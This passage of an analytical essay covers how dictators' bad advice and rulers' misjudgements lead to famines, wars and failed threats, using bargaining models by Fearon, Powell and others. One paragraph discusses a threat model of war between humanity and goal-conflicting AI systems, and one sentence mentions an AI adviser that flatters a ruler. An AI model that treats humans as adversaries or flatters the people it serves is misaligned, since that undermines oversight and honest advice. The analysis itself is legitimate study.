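The fraction on the right is the odds that the adviser's alarm is false. Suppose q is 20%, the wage is 1 and the punishment is 9. An adviser who is right 95% of the time can be 83% sure that a danger he sees is real, and will betray the ruler for a reward above 3.1. One who is right only 60% of the time can be just 27% sure. If he lies, the ruler will probably survive and punish him, so he demands a reward above 27.7. The two advisers are equally honest, but the less accurate one stays loyal because he is never sure enough of the danger to risk treason.

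The ruler therefore gives up some accuracy to get loyalty. The main result is that he picks a less able adviser when he has more to lose by falling from power, and a more able one when precautions are more burdensome. In Egorov and Sonin's repeated version of the game, a ruler who has killed his opponents can expect his successor to kill him. This gives him more to lose, so he chooses less able advisers and makes more mistakes. A dictator who came to power with brilliant people around him can rationally end up in what they call an "informational bubble".

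The adviser in this model reports only on the ruler's own safety. Applying the model to famines and wars requires assuming that an adviser who is bad at spotting plots is bad at other things too, as Egorov and Sonin do. They blame the disasters of rulers from Nicholas II to Vladimir Putin on inner circles that failed to warn them, not on treason. The assumption is reasonable, but a dictator could appoint an incompetent head of his bodyguard and still choose a good agronomist to run the farms.

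Zakharov (2016), in *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates*, reaches a similar result with a different model. In the model, subordinates choose how loyal to be, and they can hope to work for the next ruler if this one falls. The less able subordinates are more loyal. Dictators who care about economic performance hire abler people and lose power sooner, while patient dictators hire more incompetents. If this is right, the dictators who stay in power longest, and so have the most time to do damage, will tend to be badly advised.

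A ruler's own ability also affects how able a deputy he can safely appoint. In *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present*, Gehlbach previews a model in which the deputy himself might stage a coup. An inept ruler like Uganda's Idi Amin can't count on defeating him, so he has no regular deputy. Most rulers settle for someone middling, as Stalin did with Molotov. Only a very able ruler can risk a very able deputy. Gehlbach's example is Kemal Atatürk, who relied on İsmet İnönü for most of his fifteen years in power. If the model is right, incompetence would compound, because the rulers who most need good advice would be the least able to risk a capable deputy.

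A large set of appointments is a better test of the theory than historical examples chosen to fit it. Mattingly (2022), in *How the Party Commands the Gun*, collected more than 10,000 appointments in the Chinese army. Officers with personal ties to the leader generally did better. Ties counted for more when the leadership faced threats at home, and combat experience counted when it faced threats from abroad. Jetter and Swasito (2024), in *A Comment on "How the Party Commands the Gun"*, reproduced all the main results from the same data. This checks the calculations, but not whether ties are a good measure of loyalty, since a leader may also promote old colleagues because he knows which ones are competent. The findings fit what the theory predicts about appointments well, but they don't show that the loyal officers then gave worse advice.

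### The Ryazan meat affair

A small Soviet case shows how a false report can do harm that nobody at the top wanted. In 1959 the party chief of Ryazan, a region south-east of Moscow, promised Nikita Khrushchev that he would triple the region's meat production. He met the target by slaughtering dairy cows and breeding animals and buying meat from elsewhere, and the government honoured him. The next year there was little left to slaughter, production collapsed, and he killed himself in disgrace.

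Khrushchev could check how much meat arrived, and much of it was real, but he did not check the herd it came from. He wanted more meat for years to come, so he would have rejected the scheme if he had understood it, and almost all of the damage therefore belongs in the competence gap. He contributed to the damage by making his wish for a miracle so public that an ambitious official had every reason to promise one.

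### The Chinese famine of 1959–61

China's famine involved the same kind of promise across a whole country. In 1958 Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise China rapidly. The state had already taken over farming and banned private stores of grain. Each autumn it collected grain from the communes to feed the towns, pay for imported equipment and build up reserves, and peasants ate what remained in communal kitchens. Harvests fell in 1959 and again in 1960, and deaths peaked in the spring of 1960. Estimates of the death toll range from 16.5 million (the demographer Ansley Coale) through 30 million (Judith Banister) to 45 million (the historian Frank Dikötter).

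Local officials had reported far more grain than there was. They had recently seen colleagues punished in the Anti-Rightist Campaign of 1957 because their enthusiasm was in doubt, and reporting a big harvest was the easiest way to show enthusiasm. The central government later blamed these officials for misleading it. It had also run campaigns against peasants who hid grain, and its suspicion of hoarding made honest reports of a failed harvest harder to believe, as may also have happened in Ukraine.

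#### Quotas that could not adjust

Meng, Qian and Yared (2015) argue in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* that exaggeration only partly explains the famine. They calculate that even after the state had taken its share, the countryside kept on average almost three times the food it needed to prevent mass death, so the food must have been in the wrong places. They also found that provinces that produced more food per person had higher death rates during the famine, but not in other years.

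Their explanation is that the state set grain quotas in advance, based on past harvests, and could not easily change them. Suppose planners expect 300 kilograms of grain per person in a fertile district and 220 in a poor one, and want each to keep 200. The fertile district owes 100 and the poor one 20. If both harvests are 20% short, at 240 and 176, and the quotas don't change, the fertile district keeps only 140 while the poor one keeps 156, even if nobody at the top dislikes the fertile district.

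Meng and her co-authors did not trust the official harvest figures, so they estimated production from data that officials had no reason to falsify, such as weather and the suitability of the land. They also checked the pattern at county level by counting how many people born around the famine were still alive in 1990. By their rough calculation, the quota system explains 32–43% of the deaths, or about 5 million to 19 million people across the full range of death estimates.

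#### Officials who wanted promotion

Some provincial leaders enforced grain quotas more harshly than others. Kung and Chen (2011), in *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, argued that career incentives explained the difference. Some leaders were full members of the party's Central Committee, and others were only alternates. Full members had much greater privileges and power, so alternates had more to gain by impressing Beijing, and their provinces handed over more grain. As Meng and colleagues report it, this kind of zeal explains about 16% of the deaths.

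*The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura – Expression of Concern* (2023), published by the editors of the American Political Science Review, warns that the article behind that figure may contain errors, including inaccurate descriptions of how some of the estimates were produced. *The Emperor Strikes Back* (Kung, 2014) compared officials who ranked close to the line between alternates and full members, and who should therefore have been much alike. It again found that status affected how much grain they took. This is a better design, but Kung also co-wrote the first article, so the finding is not independent confirmation. The general idea is plausible even without a precise figure.

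Kung describes the famine as a case in which career incentives turned a dictator's well-intended policies into a disaster. That may be generous to Mao, but it draws attention to the officials' motives. An official who took the last grain from a commune knew what he was doing and put his career ahead of the people who lived there. The same death could therefore result from both ignorance in Beijing and indifference in the province, and an account of the ruler's errors alone would miss the indifference.

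#### What Mao knew

The best argument that Mao's part in the famine was largely error rests on how much food there was. If the countryside as a whole had nearly three times what it needed, the state could have saved most of the victims by moving grain between districts, with little loss to its exports or the towns. Even a ruler who cared only about steel would have had reason to do this, because peasants who died could no longer grow food. In Ukraine in 1932 there was far less food to spare, and feeding people would have meant giving up grain that Stalin wanted for other purposes.

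The best argument against blaming the Great Leap famine on misinformation is that one of the country's most senior officials warned Mao before the grain collection that did the most damage. In July 1959, when the party's leaders met at the mountain resort of Lushan, the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote Mao a private letter criticising the excesses of the Great Leap. Mao circulated the letter, denounced Peng and removed him from his post, and the party started a new campaign against "right opportunists". The state then took too much grain that autumn, and the worst of the dying followed a few months later.

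Peng warned of waste and exaggeration, but did not predict tens of millions of deaths. Mao may have taken the warning for a bid for power, as a ruler who fears his colleagues is likely to take any criticism. But by punishing Peng just as the harvest was failing, Mao showed officials across China that they could be punished for reporting bad news, and this caused some of his later ignorance.

Mao's ignorance probably accounts for most of the harm up to the Lushan conference. After it, he was at least accepting a serious risk that his critics were right. By the harvest of 1960, after a terrible spring, it is hard to believe that the leaders in Beijing did not know people were starving, although they may not have known how many. Deaths from then on look much more like the result of the priorities they chose than of ignorance.

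### The decision to invade Ukraine

People who say that dictators get bad advice now usually cite Putin's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Egorov and Sonin, whose paper centers on the invasion, note that Putin had come to rely on old personal connections instead of professional officials, and had given high posts to as many as seven of his former bodyguards. They also cite work that found he ignored the advice of military and foreign policy experts, public and private, unless it supported the war.

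Putin's appointments are fairly well documented, and so is one meeting of his security council. On 21 February 2022, Russian television showed him calling its members up one by one to back recognition of two breakaway regions in eastern Ukraine. When the head of foreign intelligence stumbled over his lines, Putin told him to speak plainly. The scene shows how hard it was to disagree with Putin in public, but not what any of them had told him in private.

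Accounts of what the intelligence services reported about Ukraine's will to fight, and of how Putin interpreted it, rest mostly on inference. Egorov and Sonin say there is a mass of evidence for a botched process at the top, but they call it anecdotal, and much of what they cite is journalism. Researchers have no captured archives like those US Joint Forces Command had for Iraq. The theory's basic argument about viziers was in print more than ten years before the invasion, which counts in its favour because nobody designed it to explain the war.

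Even if Putin was badly misinformed, he might have invaded Ukraine with accurate information too. Many analysts before the war thought he was bluffing, because theories of war as a failed bargain imply that both sides should prefer a deal to the losses of fighting. Either he misjudged those losses or the analysts misjudged how much he wanted Ukraine. He was still fighting in March 2026, long after he had learned that the war would not be quick, which might suggest that he thought Ukraine was worth the losses. But this is rather weak evidence, because getting out of a war can be more dangerous for a ruler than never starting it.

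We can say with moderate confidence that he expected a short war and would have hesitated over a long one. But the evidence falls well short of showing that honest intelligence would have prevented the invasion.

### When rulers choose their ignorance

Someone who thinks rulers' aims explain most catastrophes could use the same evidence to support that view. Saddam punished people for bringing bad news, Mao removed Peng, and the ruler in Egorov and Sonin's model deliberately picks a mediocre adviser. If a ruler is ignorant because he prefers power to the truth, his incompetence is a product of his values, and replacing him with someone who wants power less would also remove the ignorance.

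This is right about the cause, but better information could still help. In the model, appointing the mediocre adviser is the best the ruler can do by his own aims, because everyone who could tell him the truth could also betray him. But some of the decisions he then makes with that adviser's help are still errors, since he would reject them if he knew more. He would welcome the truth from a source that had nothing to gain from his fall.

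Nero may have been different, since he might not have welcomed honest criticism of his music even from a loyal critic. A ruler who enjoys flattery for its own sake, or who does not want to know about a famine because then he might have to do something, would turn down good information even if he could get it easily and safely. He would be happy with an AI adviser that flattered him. Mao's response to Peng at Lushan could be explained by distrust or by this kind of unwillingness to know. A source Mao trusted might have changed his mind if he thought Peng was plotting against him, but not if he could not bear to hear that the Great Leap had failed.

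In Egorov and Sonin's model, the ruler's fear comes from what will happen to him if he falls, not simply from his character. His fate depends partly on what he did to others and partly on how his successors treat deposed rulers. A dictator who could retire safely could therefore risk appointing cleverer advisers. Egorov and Sonin mention that Francisco Franco brought in able economic reformers in Spain in the late 1950s, after repression had fallen sharply.

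### Bad advice in elected governments

Elected leaders have less to fear from clever subordinates, because losing office does not usually mean losing their lives. They also hear more of what people think. A review of Wintrobe's book from the Independent Institute, an American think tank, notes that people in a democracy can speak without fear and vote out leaders who break their promises, though neither remedy works perfectly.

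One reason is groupthink, in which the members of a close-knit team keep their doubts to themselves to preserve agreement. Wanting to stay on the team is enough to keep them quiet, even if they have no fear of prison. Another reason is the electoral calendar. A president who faces voters in two years gains little from a precaution whose benefits will come in fifteen, and his advisers learn not to raise it. Some of this is not error, since a leader who cares only about the next election may be serving his own aims very well.

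The 2003 invasion of Iraq shows that an elected government can badly misjudge a war. Egorov and Sonin treat it as a prominent exception to the rule that dictatorships start modern wars. They think the decision to invade rested partly on a dramatic underestimate of the costs of civil war and reconstruction, although the military operation went roughly as planned. They add that the war did enormous harm to Iraqis without threatening stability in the United States, whereas Saddam's wars shook his own regime. American leaders therefore had less reason than Saddam to judge correctly, because most of the people a mistake would harm could not vote in American elections.

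Comparisons of outcomes suggest that dictatorships do worse, but they are hard to interpret. Meng and colleagues point out that more than 60% of famine deaths in the twentieth century happened in non-market economies, such as those of China, the Soviet Union and North Korea. All three were also dictatorships, so the figure doesn't show how much of the harm came from frightened bureaucracies and how much from central planning. Egorov and Sonin cite cleaner evidence from a study by the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken of leaders who died unexpectedly. Such deaths are more or less random, so a change in the economy afterwards is evidence of the leader's effect on it. Individual leaders did the most damage where nobody could constrain them. That fits the view that advice matters most where a ruler is free to ignore it, but the pattern would be the same if unconstrained rulers simply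 had worse aims.

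## How misjudgement leads to war

War destroys part of what the two governments are fighting over. If both could foresee who would end up with what, they could agree on that division beforehand and save the lives and money the war would use up. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argued that anyone explaining a war has to show what stops governments from reaching such an agreement. The fact that both want the same province is not enough, since people who want the same thing usually bargain over it.

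Fearon looked for explanations of war other than two familiar ones: that leaders are irrational, and that other people suffer the harm from their wars. Both of these matter here, since the first is about competence and the second is about aims. His model is still a good place to start, because it shows how large a mistake must be to cause a war.

### The range of possible deals

Suppose countries A and B dispute territory worth 1 to each. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p, and the war costs them c_A and c_B, measured in the same units as the territory. Fighting is worth p − c_A to A and 1 − p − c_B to B. A will accept any share above p − c_A, and B will let A have any share below p + c_B. Because both costs are positive, p + c_B is always larger than p − c_A, and both countries prefer any share for A between these two values to war. This range is c_A + c_B wide, which is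 the total cost of the war.

In Fearon's illustration, two players can split $100, or each can pay $20 to fight for all of it with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each, so both prefer any split that leaves each with more than $30.

The result assumes that the two sides can divide what they are fighting over. The Franco-Prussian War grew out of a quarrel about which prince should have the Spanish throne, and two princes could not have taken turns on it. Fearon doubts that indivisible stakes explain many wars, because governments can usually compensate the side that gives way with money or concessions on other matters.

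He also assumes that leaders do not enjoy gambling for its own sake. He thinks few rulers have preferred an all-or-nothing bet to a safe share, though Hitler may have been one. Such a ruler would be reckless, like the one who valued the province at 20, and better information would not change that.

### When the two sides disagree about who would win

Now suppose A believes that it would win with probability p_A, while B believes that A would win with probability p_B. A will not accept less than p_A − c_A, and B will not concede more than p_B + c_B. No deal can satisfy both if

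p_A − p_B > c_A + c_B

Suppose war would cost each side 0.10 of the value of what they are fighting over, and A's true chance of winning is 0.50. If both knew this, any settlement giving A a share between 0.40 and 0.60 would be better for both than fighting. But A thinks its chance is 0.65, and B thinks A's chance is 0.40. They fight because their estimates differ by 0.25, which is more than the combined cost of 0.20.

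| A's estimate of its chance | B's estimate of A's chance | Least A will accept | Most B will concede | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.50 | War |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.50 | Deal possible |
| 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 | Deal possible |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 | Deal possible |

Correcting either side's estimate would make a deal possible, so good intelligence on one side might be enough. The side that stayed overconfident would get better terms. If only B learned the truth, A would get at least 0.55 of the territory, where it might otherwise have had to settle for 0.40. Overconfidence can therefore help a ruler, which may be one reason it persists.

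Errors of this kind do not cancel out over many disputes, though people who think aims decide outcomes tend to assume they do. Suppose each side is independently as likely to overrate its own chances by 0.15 as to underrate them by 0.15. Both are right on average, but in a quarter of disputes both overrate themselves, which puts their estimates 0.30 apart, and they fight. When both underrate themselves they make peace, but they would also have made peace if their estimates had been accurate.

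A ruler's aims enter the model through the costs. Fearon's c_A is the cost of the war relative to what A could gain, so it is small for a ruler who wants the territory badly or does not care who dies for it. Suppose two such rulers each put the cost of war at only 0.02. A disagreement of 0.05 is then enough to start a war that rulers who put the cost at 0.10 would easily have avoided. As in the flooded town, aims and errors interact, so making the rulers either kinder or better informed could prevent the war.

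The war between Russia and Japan in 1904 fits the model well. According to Fearon, Russian leaders believed they could almost certainly beat Japan, and most European observers agreed. The Japanese chief of staff gave his own side about a 50% chance if it attacked at once, so the two sides' estimates added up to well over 100%. Japan had repeatedly offered to compromise over Korea and Manchuria in 1903, but the Tsar's government refused to concede much because it did not think Japan would dare to fight. The Tsar was not eager for the war, which he and his advisers saw as an expensive distraction from Europe, and he lost it. Refusing to compromise was therefore an error by his own aims. Japan took a gamble by attacking, but it had judged the odds fairly carefully.

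### Why they do not compare notes

Japan knew that its intelligence service was far better than Russia's and that its army had improved a great deal in ten years. This information might have changed Russian minds, but the Russians had no reason to believe a Japanese official who told them. Japan could not have convinced them without revealing its plan of attack, which would have made the plan useless.

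Two rational governments with different information could in principle share it and agree on the odds. Fearon thinks the real difficulty is that they don't share it, because each also wants a good bargain, and a government that would back down has every reason to claim that it would fight. A bare claim is therefore not very credible. Governments can make their claims more believable by mobilising troops or publicly staking their reputation, but these steps are convincing largely because they carry a real risk of war.

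In July 1914 Russian officials warned Germany that Russia would not stand by if Austria attacked Serbia. The warnings were accurate, but the German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg" and the Germans took little notice. The German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, did not want Germany to look like the aggressor, so he concealed how strongly it was backing Austria and avoided asking Britain directly what it would do. Fearon suggests that the British foreign secretary may therefore not have seen the need for a stronger warning until 29 July, when it was much harder for anyone to back down. Fearon acknowledges that an important school of historians thinks Germany wanted the war. If they are right, franker telegrams might have changed little except when the war began.

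A government can also reason perfectly and still end up at war because it doesn't know how strong its opponent is. Suppose a contented state faces a rival that demands land. A strong rival would have a 75% chance of winning a war and a weak one would have a 25% chance, and war would again lose each side the equivalent of 0.10 of the land. A strong rival will therefore fight unless it gets 0.65 of the land, while a weak one will settle for 0.15. Suppose also that the contented state thinks the two are equally likely. If it offers 0.65, it guarantees peace and keeps 0.35. If it offers 0.15, it keeps 0.85 if the rival is weak and gets a war worth 0.15 if the rival is strong, an average of 0.50. The low offer is the better bet, but it leads to war half the time.

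Under the definitions used so far, such a war still counts as part of the competence gap, because the contented state would have offered more if it had known its rival was strong. But the state made no mistake of judgement, and cleverer advisers with the same facts would have recommended the same offer. To prevent such a war, a strong rival needs a way to prove its strength without revealing its plans.

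### Can optimism survive a willing opponent?

If both sides are rational, it is a little strange for both to keep expecting to do well out of a war, because each side's readiness to fight is evidence that it knows something the other doesn't. Fey and Ramsay (2007), in *Mutual Optimism and War*, argue that once each side takes this into account, mutual optimism cannot cause a war between them.

They illustrate the argument with a dice game. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. If both agree to play, whoever rolled higher wins 1 from the other, and each also pays a small fee. If either refuses, nobody pays anything. Suppose Alice plans to play with a 4 or more, since a 4 beats or ties most of Bob's possible rolls. Bob will reason the same way, so if he agrees to play, he has at least a 4, and Alice's 4 can only tie or lose. She should therefore refuse with a 4, and so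 should he. Now 5 is the lowest number that anyone plays, and the same reasoning rules it out. If both rolled a 6, they would tie and still pay the fee, so neither of them ever plays.

In the earlier example, A believed that it had a 0.65 chance of winning. When A finds that B would rather fight than give in, A should suspect that it has overrated its own chances, and B should suspect the same of itself. Fey and Ramsay show that this reasoning leads to peace in every game that meets certain conditions, chiefly that war requires both sides to stand firm and that either can choose a settlement instead. They extend the result to leaders who process information imperfectly in some ways, such as taking it at face value, but they also show that optimism can lead to war if certain conditions are violated.

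Slantchev and Tarar, in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, reply that the crucial condition is unrealistic. Alice can stop the game by refusing to play, but a country cannot usually stop an invasion by asking for more talks. If it could, the result would be what they call "substantively silly", because a state that was happy with things as they were would never have to concede anything. It could block any threatened attack by making another useless offer.

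They also answer the objection that a state should lose its optimism as soon as its rival rejects the first offer. If the earlier example includes a third kind of rival, with a 50% chance of winning, and all three kinds are equally likely, the contented state's best opening offer is still 0.15. If the rival refuses, the state learns that the rival is not weak, but not whether it is middling or strong. Offering 0.40 would satisfy only a middling rival, but it is worth 0.375 to the state on average, slightly more than the 0.35 it would keep by offering enough to satisfy either. So the state risks a second refusal, even though it has learned everything it could from the first.

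Slantchev and Tarar seem right that one government can often force war on another that would rather talk. But their argument stretches the meaning of optimism. They call the contented state optimistic whenever it thinks the chance of a strong rival is low enough to justify the low offer. In the two-rival example, the cut-off is (0.75 − 0.25) / (0.75 − 0.25 + 0.20), or about 71%. A state that thought its rival was 70% likely to be strong would therefore count as optimistic, despite giving itself only a 40% chance of winning. In *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight* (2011), Fey and Ramsay argue that mutual optimism is neither necessary nor sufficient for war in models where either side can start one. Part of the disagreement is therefore about what "optimism" means.

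The dispute matters for how such wars could be prevented. If Fey and Ramsay's conditions hold, two sides that fight because each expects to win must have reasoned badly, and an adviser could help by asking what the other side knows that makes it willing to fight. If Slantchev and Tarar are right, both sides may have already considered that question and still be unable to answer it.

### Wars that better information would not prevent

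Some wars start even though each side understands the other perfectly well. Suppose B is growing stronger, and A expects to be at its mercy in ten years. Both would rather avoid war now by having B promise never to exploit its new strength. But as Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains, both know that nothing will hold B to that promise once it is dominant, so A may attack first. Fearon stresses that A may do this even if it doesn't fear being invaded. Nobody thought Iraq would invade the United States, for example, and he reads the 1991 war over Kuwait as an attempt to stop Iraq from gaining enough oil to dictate terms to its customers.

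Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, works out how large the shift in power has to be. Let d be the share of the territory's value that war destroys, and let Δ be the increase in the rising state's chance of winning. If both sides care enough about the future, the declining state attacks when

Δ(1 − d) > d

If war destroys a fifth of the value at stake, the declining state attacks only if Δ, the rise in the other state's chance of winning, is more than 0.25. Suppose the rising state's chance of winning is 30% today. The declining state would win 70% of the time, so fighting now is worth 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 to it. If the rising state's chance will soon reach 50%, the declining state will later have to give it 0.40 and will keep 0.60, so it waits. If the chance will reach 60%, the declining state will keep only 0.52, so it attacks.

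Nobody in this example is mistaken, and accurate information could even make things worse, since a declining state that did not see the change coming would have no reason to attack. Powell shows that the same mechanism can start a war when striking first brings a large advantage, because every day a state spends talking gives its opponent a chance to strike. It can also start one when a small concession, such as a mountain pass, would make the next demand much harder to refuse. (Threats and promises can fail in other ways too, which need separate treatment.)

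Powell doubts that lack of information explains how the Second World War began in Europe. Britain was very unsure of Hitler's ambitions in the 1930s, and made larger and larger concessions in the hope of satisfying him. War came after Britain had grown more certain of what he wanted, not because it had guessed wrong and offered slightly too little. A few days before the war began, the British foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that if Hitler really meant to annex land in the east, he could not "see any way of accommodating him". An accurate report in 1936 on Hitler's plans might have led Britain to fight sooner, but probably not to make a lasting deal with him, so most of the harm here was due to his aims.

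Long wars are also hard to blame on ignorance, because after a few years of fighting each side usually knows the other's strength and determination well. Powell reports that 70 of the 123 civil wars that started between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years, and 39 lasted at least ten. Wars between states tend to be shorter, with an average of about fifteen months for the 78 fought between 1816 and 1985. If a mistake starts a war and something else keeps it going, an estimate of the harm caused by error should include the later deaths only if peace would have lasted without the mistake.

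Commitment problems also weaken the hope that a sufficiently clever AI system would avoid wars. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies Fearon's model to AI systems that are roughly as powerful as humanity and whose goals conflict with ours. He expects disagreement about who would win, because AI capabilities are hard to measure and such a war would have no precedent. He also expects AI capabilities to grow quickly and sometimes in jumps, which makes promises worthless in Powell's model. An AI system could understand all this and still be unable to make people trust it. But Goldstein excludes systems vastly stronger than humans, which would have little to lose by fighting us. Davidson has in mind systems closer to these, for which the bargaining model matters much less than the system's goals.

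### Leaders who gain while their people pay

So far A and B have been single actors, but the person who decides on a war rarely bears all of its losses. Jackson and Morelli (2007), in *Political Bias and War*, compare the ratio of a leader's possible gains to his possible losses from a war with the same ratio for the whole country. If the two ratios are equal, and both sides can be held to a treaty, some payment from one country to the other will always prevent the war. If the leader's share of the gains is large enough compared with his share of the losses, there may be no payment that would prevent it.

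Powell models a faction that fights to stay in power, and its interests can differ greatly from the country's. For example, suppose the country has a 60% chance of winning a war that would destroy a fifth of the disputed territory's value. The country as a whole should accept any peaceful share of the territory above 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, and its opponent would concede up to 0.68. Suppose also that whichever faction is in power keeps 90% of what the country has, and the other gets 10%. The ruling faction has a 50% chance of staying in power if there is peace, but a 90% chance if it fights and wins. Peace with a share x is worth 0.5x to the faction, and war is worth 0.48 × (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), or about 0.39. The faction will therefore refuse any share below about 0.79, which is more than the opponent would concede.

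The ruling faction has judged the odds correctly and is serving its own aims well, so by the definitions used here it has made no error. Citizens might call the war a terrible mistake, judging it by their own interests. A better intelligence service would not help them. They would need to make the ruler bear more of the burden of war, or make victory less useful for staying in office.

### Why losing a war is weak evidence of error

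Treisman's definition implies that a bad result does not prove a mistake. Japan's decision to attack in 1904, for example, would have been no worse if Japan had lost. A ruler can also win a war that he should not have started. Country A in the first example might win the whole territory, but fighting was worth only 0.40 to it on average, and a deal could have given it 0.50.

Comparing how often different governments lose wars is not a much better way to measure misjudgement. Suppose two rulers always know their exact chances. The first, who has to face voters, attacks only when his chance of winning is above 80%. The second, who doesn't much mind losing soldiers, attacks whenever it is above 40%. If their opportunities are spread evenly over the possible odds, the first will lose about 10% of his wars and the second about 30%. The second loses three times as often because he accepts worse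 odds, even though he never misjudges them. So even if dictators lose a larger share of their wars than elected leaders do, the reason could as easily be their aims as bad advice.

Chance is another reason that single wars are poor evidence. *War Is in the Error Term*, a response to Fearon, argues that bargaining fails because of uncertainty, so explaining why one particular crisis ended in war is like explaining why a coin came up heads. This seems a little too pessimistic when historians can read what leaders expected beforehand. Russian and Japanese leaders' estimates in 1904 are much better evidence of who was mistaken than the outcome of the war is. Such records are rare, though, and leaders have reasons to sound more confident to their colleagues than they feel.

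### Iraq in 2003

The Iraq War involved nearly all of these causes at once. Saddam mainly misjudged American resolve, doubting that the United States would invade. The Bush administration overestimated Iraq's arsenal and misjudged the cost of an occupation. Neither side's errors were simply wrong estimates of who would win a battle.

Saddam bluffed by staying vague about his weapons, because he could not easily tell Washington that they were gone without also telling his neighbours. This is an unusually bad case of Fearon's problem of private information. Most bluffers pretend to be strong to get better terms from the country they are bargaining with, whereas Saddam's bluff may have protected him from his neighbours but made an American attack more likely.

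When he finally decided to cooperate with the inspectors, he was in effect trying to choose a settlement over a war, as Fey and Ramsay's model allows. This failed, partly because the United States could invade whether or not he cooperated. On this point, the case supports Slantchev and Tarar's argument.

The American side of the Iraq war shows how a false belief can create a commitment problem. According to scholars at Duck of Minerva, Washington feared an Iraqi nuclear weapon. If Iraq had been close to getting one, Washington could have put little trust in a promise from Saddam not to exploit it, and attacking first could have been rational in Powell's model. But no such shift in power was coming, so better information would have removed the problem.

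The underestimate of the war's costs that Egorov and Sonin describe may have been even more important, because it matters whichever school of historians is right about American motives. Suppose, using invented numbers, that leaving Saddam alone was worth 0 to the United States, removing him was worth 1, and permanent, intrusive inspections were worth something in between. If the administration thought it had a 95% chance of success and expected a loss of 0.05 from the war, it would have refused anything worth less than 0.90. If it had expected a loss of 0.40, it should have accepted anything worth more than 0.55, and strict inspections might have been enough. An administration bent on preserving American dominance would have had as much reason to weigh these losses as one worried about terrorism, since a long and expensive occupation served neither aim.

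Even if the Bush administration had predicted the war's harm accurately, it might still have invaded Iraq, because an administration that gave Iraqi lives little weight would have discounted much of that harm. It is also unclear what Saddam could have done with better information. By early 2003, Washington would have believed few concessions short of his giving up power, which he cared about more than anything else. He probably had a better chance to avoid the war in the 1990s, but to convince the inspectors then, he would have had to admit years of lies and let his neighbours see how weak he was.

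## How threats and commitments are mishandled

Davidson lists threats and commitments among the things that people handle badly. A ruler who threatens a neighbour usually hopes to get what he wants without doing the harm. If the neighbour refuses and he carries out the threat anyway, he pays for the bombs or the blockade and gets no concession, while the neighbour suffers. Both would have been better off without the threat, unless the ruler enjoys the harm or can take what he wanted by force.

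### When a threat pays

Once a target has refused, the threatener has no immediate reason to carry out his threat, because punishing the target would hurt him too and won't undo the refusal. A target who expects him to think this way will ignore the threat. So he needs a commitment, such as a public vow he would be humiliated to break. A commitment makes the target more likely to yield, but it also stops the threatener from backing down if he has misjudged the target.

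Let g be what he gains if the target yields, k what it costs him to carry out the threat, and q the chance that the target yields. If he is fully committed, the threat is worth qg − (1 − q)k to him on average. This is positive when

q > k / (g + k)

Suppose a threatener gains 10 (g) if the target yields and loses 5 (k) if he has to carry out the threat. The threat is worth making only if the probability that the target yields (q) is above one third. If he believes q is 0.6, he expects 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = +4 and makes the threat. If q is really 0.2, his expected payoff is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 5 = −2, and he would have kept quiet if he had known. Suppose also that the target loses 10 by yielding and 30 by being punished. Its expected loss is then 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 30 = 26. The threatener's mistake leaves him 2 worse off on average and the target 26 worse off, so he has much less reason to check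 his estimate than the target would like.

The opposite mistake protects the target. A ruler who thinks q is 0.2 when it is 0.6 makes no threat, which spares the target an average loss of 18. Giving threateners better information would therefore prevent some threats and cause others.

Even rulers whose guesses of q are right on average will make too many bad threats. Suppose q is always 0.3, slightly too low for a threat to be worth making, and half of all rulers guess 0.1 while the other half guess 0.5. Only those who guess 0.5 make threats, and they lose 0.5 each on average. The others never find out that their guess was too low, and nobody records the threats they didn't make.

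### What the target should do

In a single encounter, the target in this example should yield, since losing 10 is better than losing 30. But a ruler with a reputation for yielding will attract more threats. If twenty neighbours could each make the same threat and he gives in to all of them, he loses 200.

If he always refuses, and everyone knows it, most of the neighbours have no reason to threaten him. A few will do it anyway, because they misjudge him or like hurting him. He loses 60 by refusing if two neighbours do this, and 240 if eight do. Always refusing is the better policy only if fewer than a third of the neighbours would ignore his reputation. He could do a little better by yielding slightly less than a third of the time, since a well-informed neighbour still wouldn't profit from a threat, but such a precise reputation would be hard to build.

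*Goliath's Curse* (Sechser 2010) uses this worry about reputation to explain why strong countries so often fail to coerce weak ones. A challenger who understands what the target would lose by looking weak can ask for less, or offer something in return, and the target will give way. But Sechser argues that military strength contributes to the information problems challengers face.

Strength can also make a promise of restraint harder to believe. A target has no reason to yield if it expects to suffer anyway. The steps that make a threat more believable make the promise to spare an obedient target less so, which *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage* calls the assurance dilemma. Let r be the chance of punishment if the target refuses, and s the chance of punishment even if it yields. With the same numbers as before, the target yields only if 10 + 30s is less than 30r, or r − s is more than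 one third. A modest power might have r = 0.6 and s = 0.1, so the difference is 0.5 and the target yields. A much stronger power might have r = 0.9 and s = 0.6. Its threat is more credible, but the difference is only 0.3, so the target refuses.

*Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* argues that powerful states need a reputation for restraint, and supports this with a survey of Americans about a hypothetical dispute with China. The trap Saddam faced over sanctions was partly a problem of assurances that lacked credibility.

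### How often threats succeed

*Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser, 2011) covers 210 cases in which one state demanded that another change something and threatened force if it did not. The target complied fully in 87 of them (41.4%).

| Type of threat | Full compliance |
|---|---|
| Challenger spent more on its military than the target | 36.2% of 163 |
| Challenger did not | 59.6% of 47 |
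| Challenger had nuclear weapons and the target did not | 18.2% of 33 |
| No such nuclear advantage | 45.8% of 177 |
| Challenger made a show of force | 50.0% of 162 |
| Challenger made none | 12.5% of 48 |

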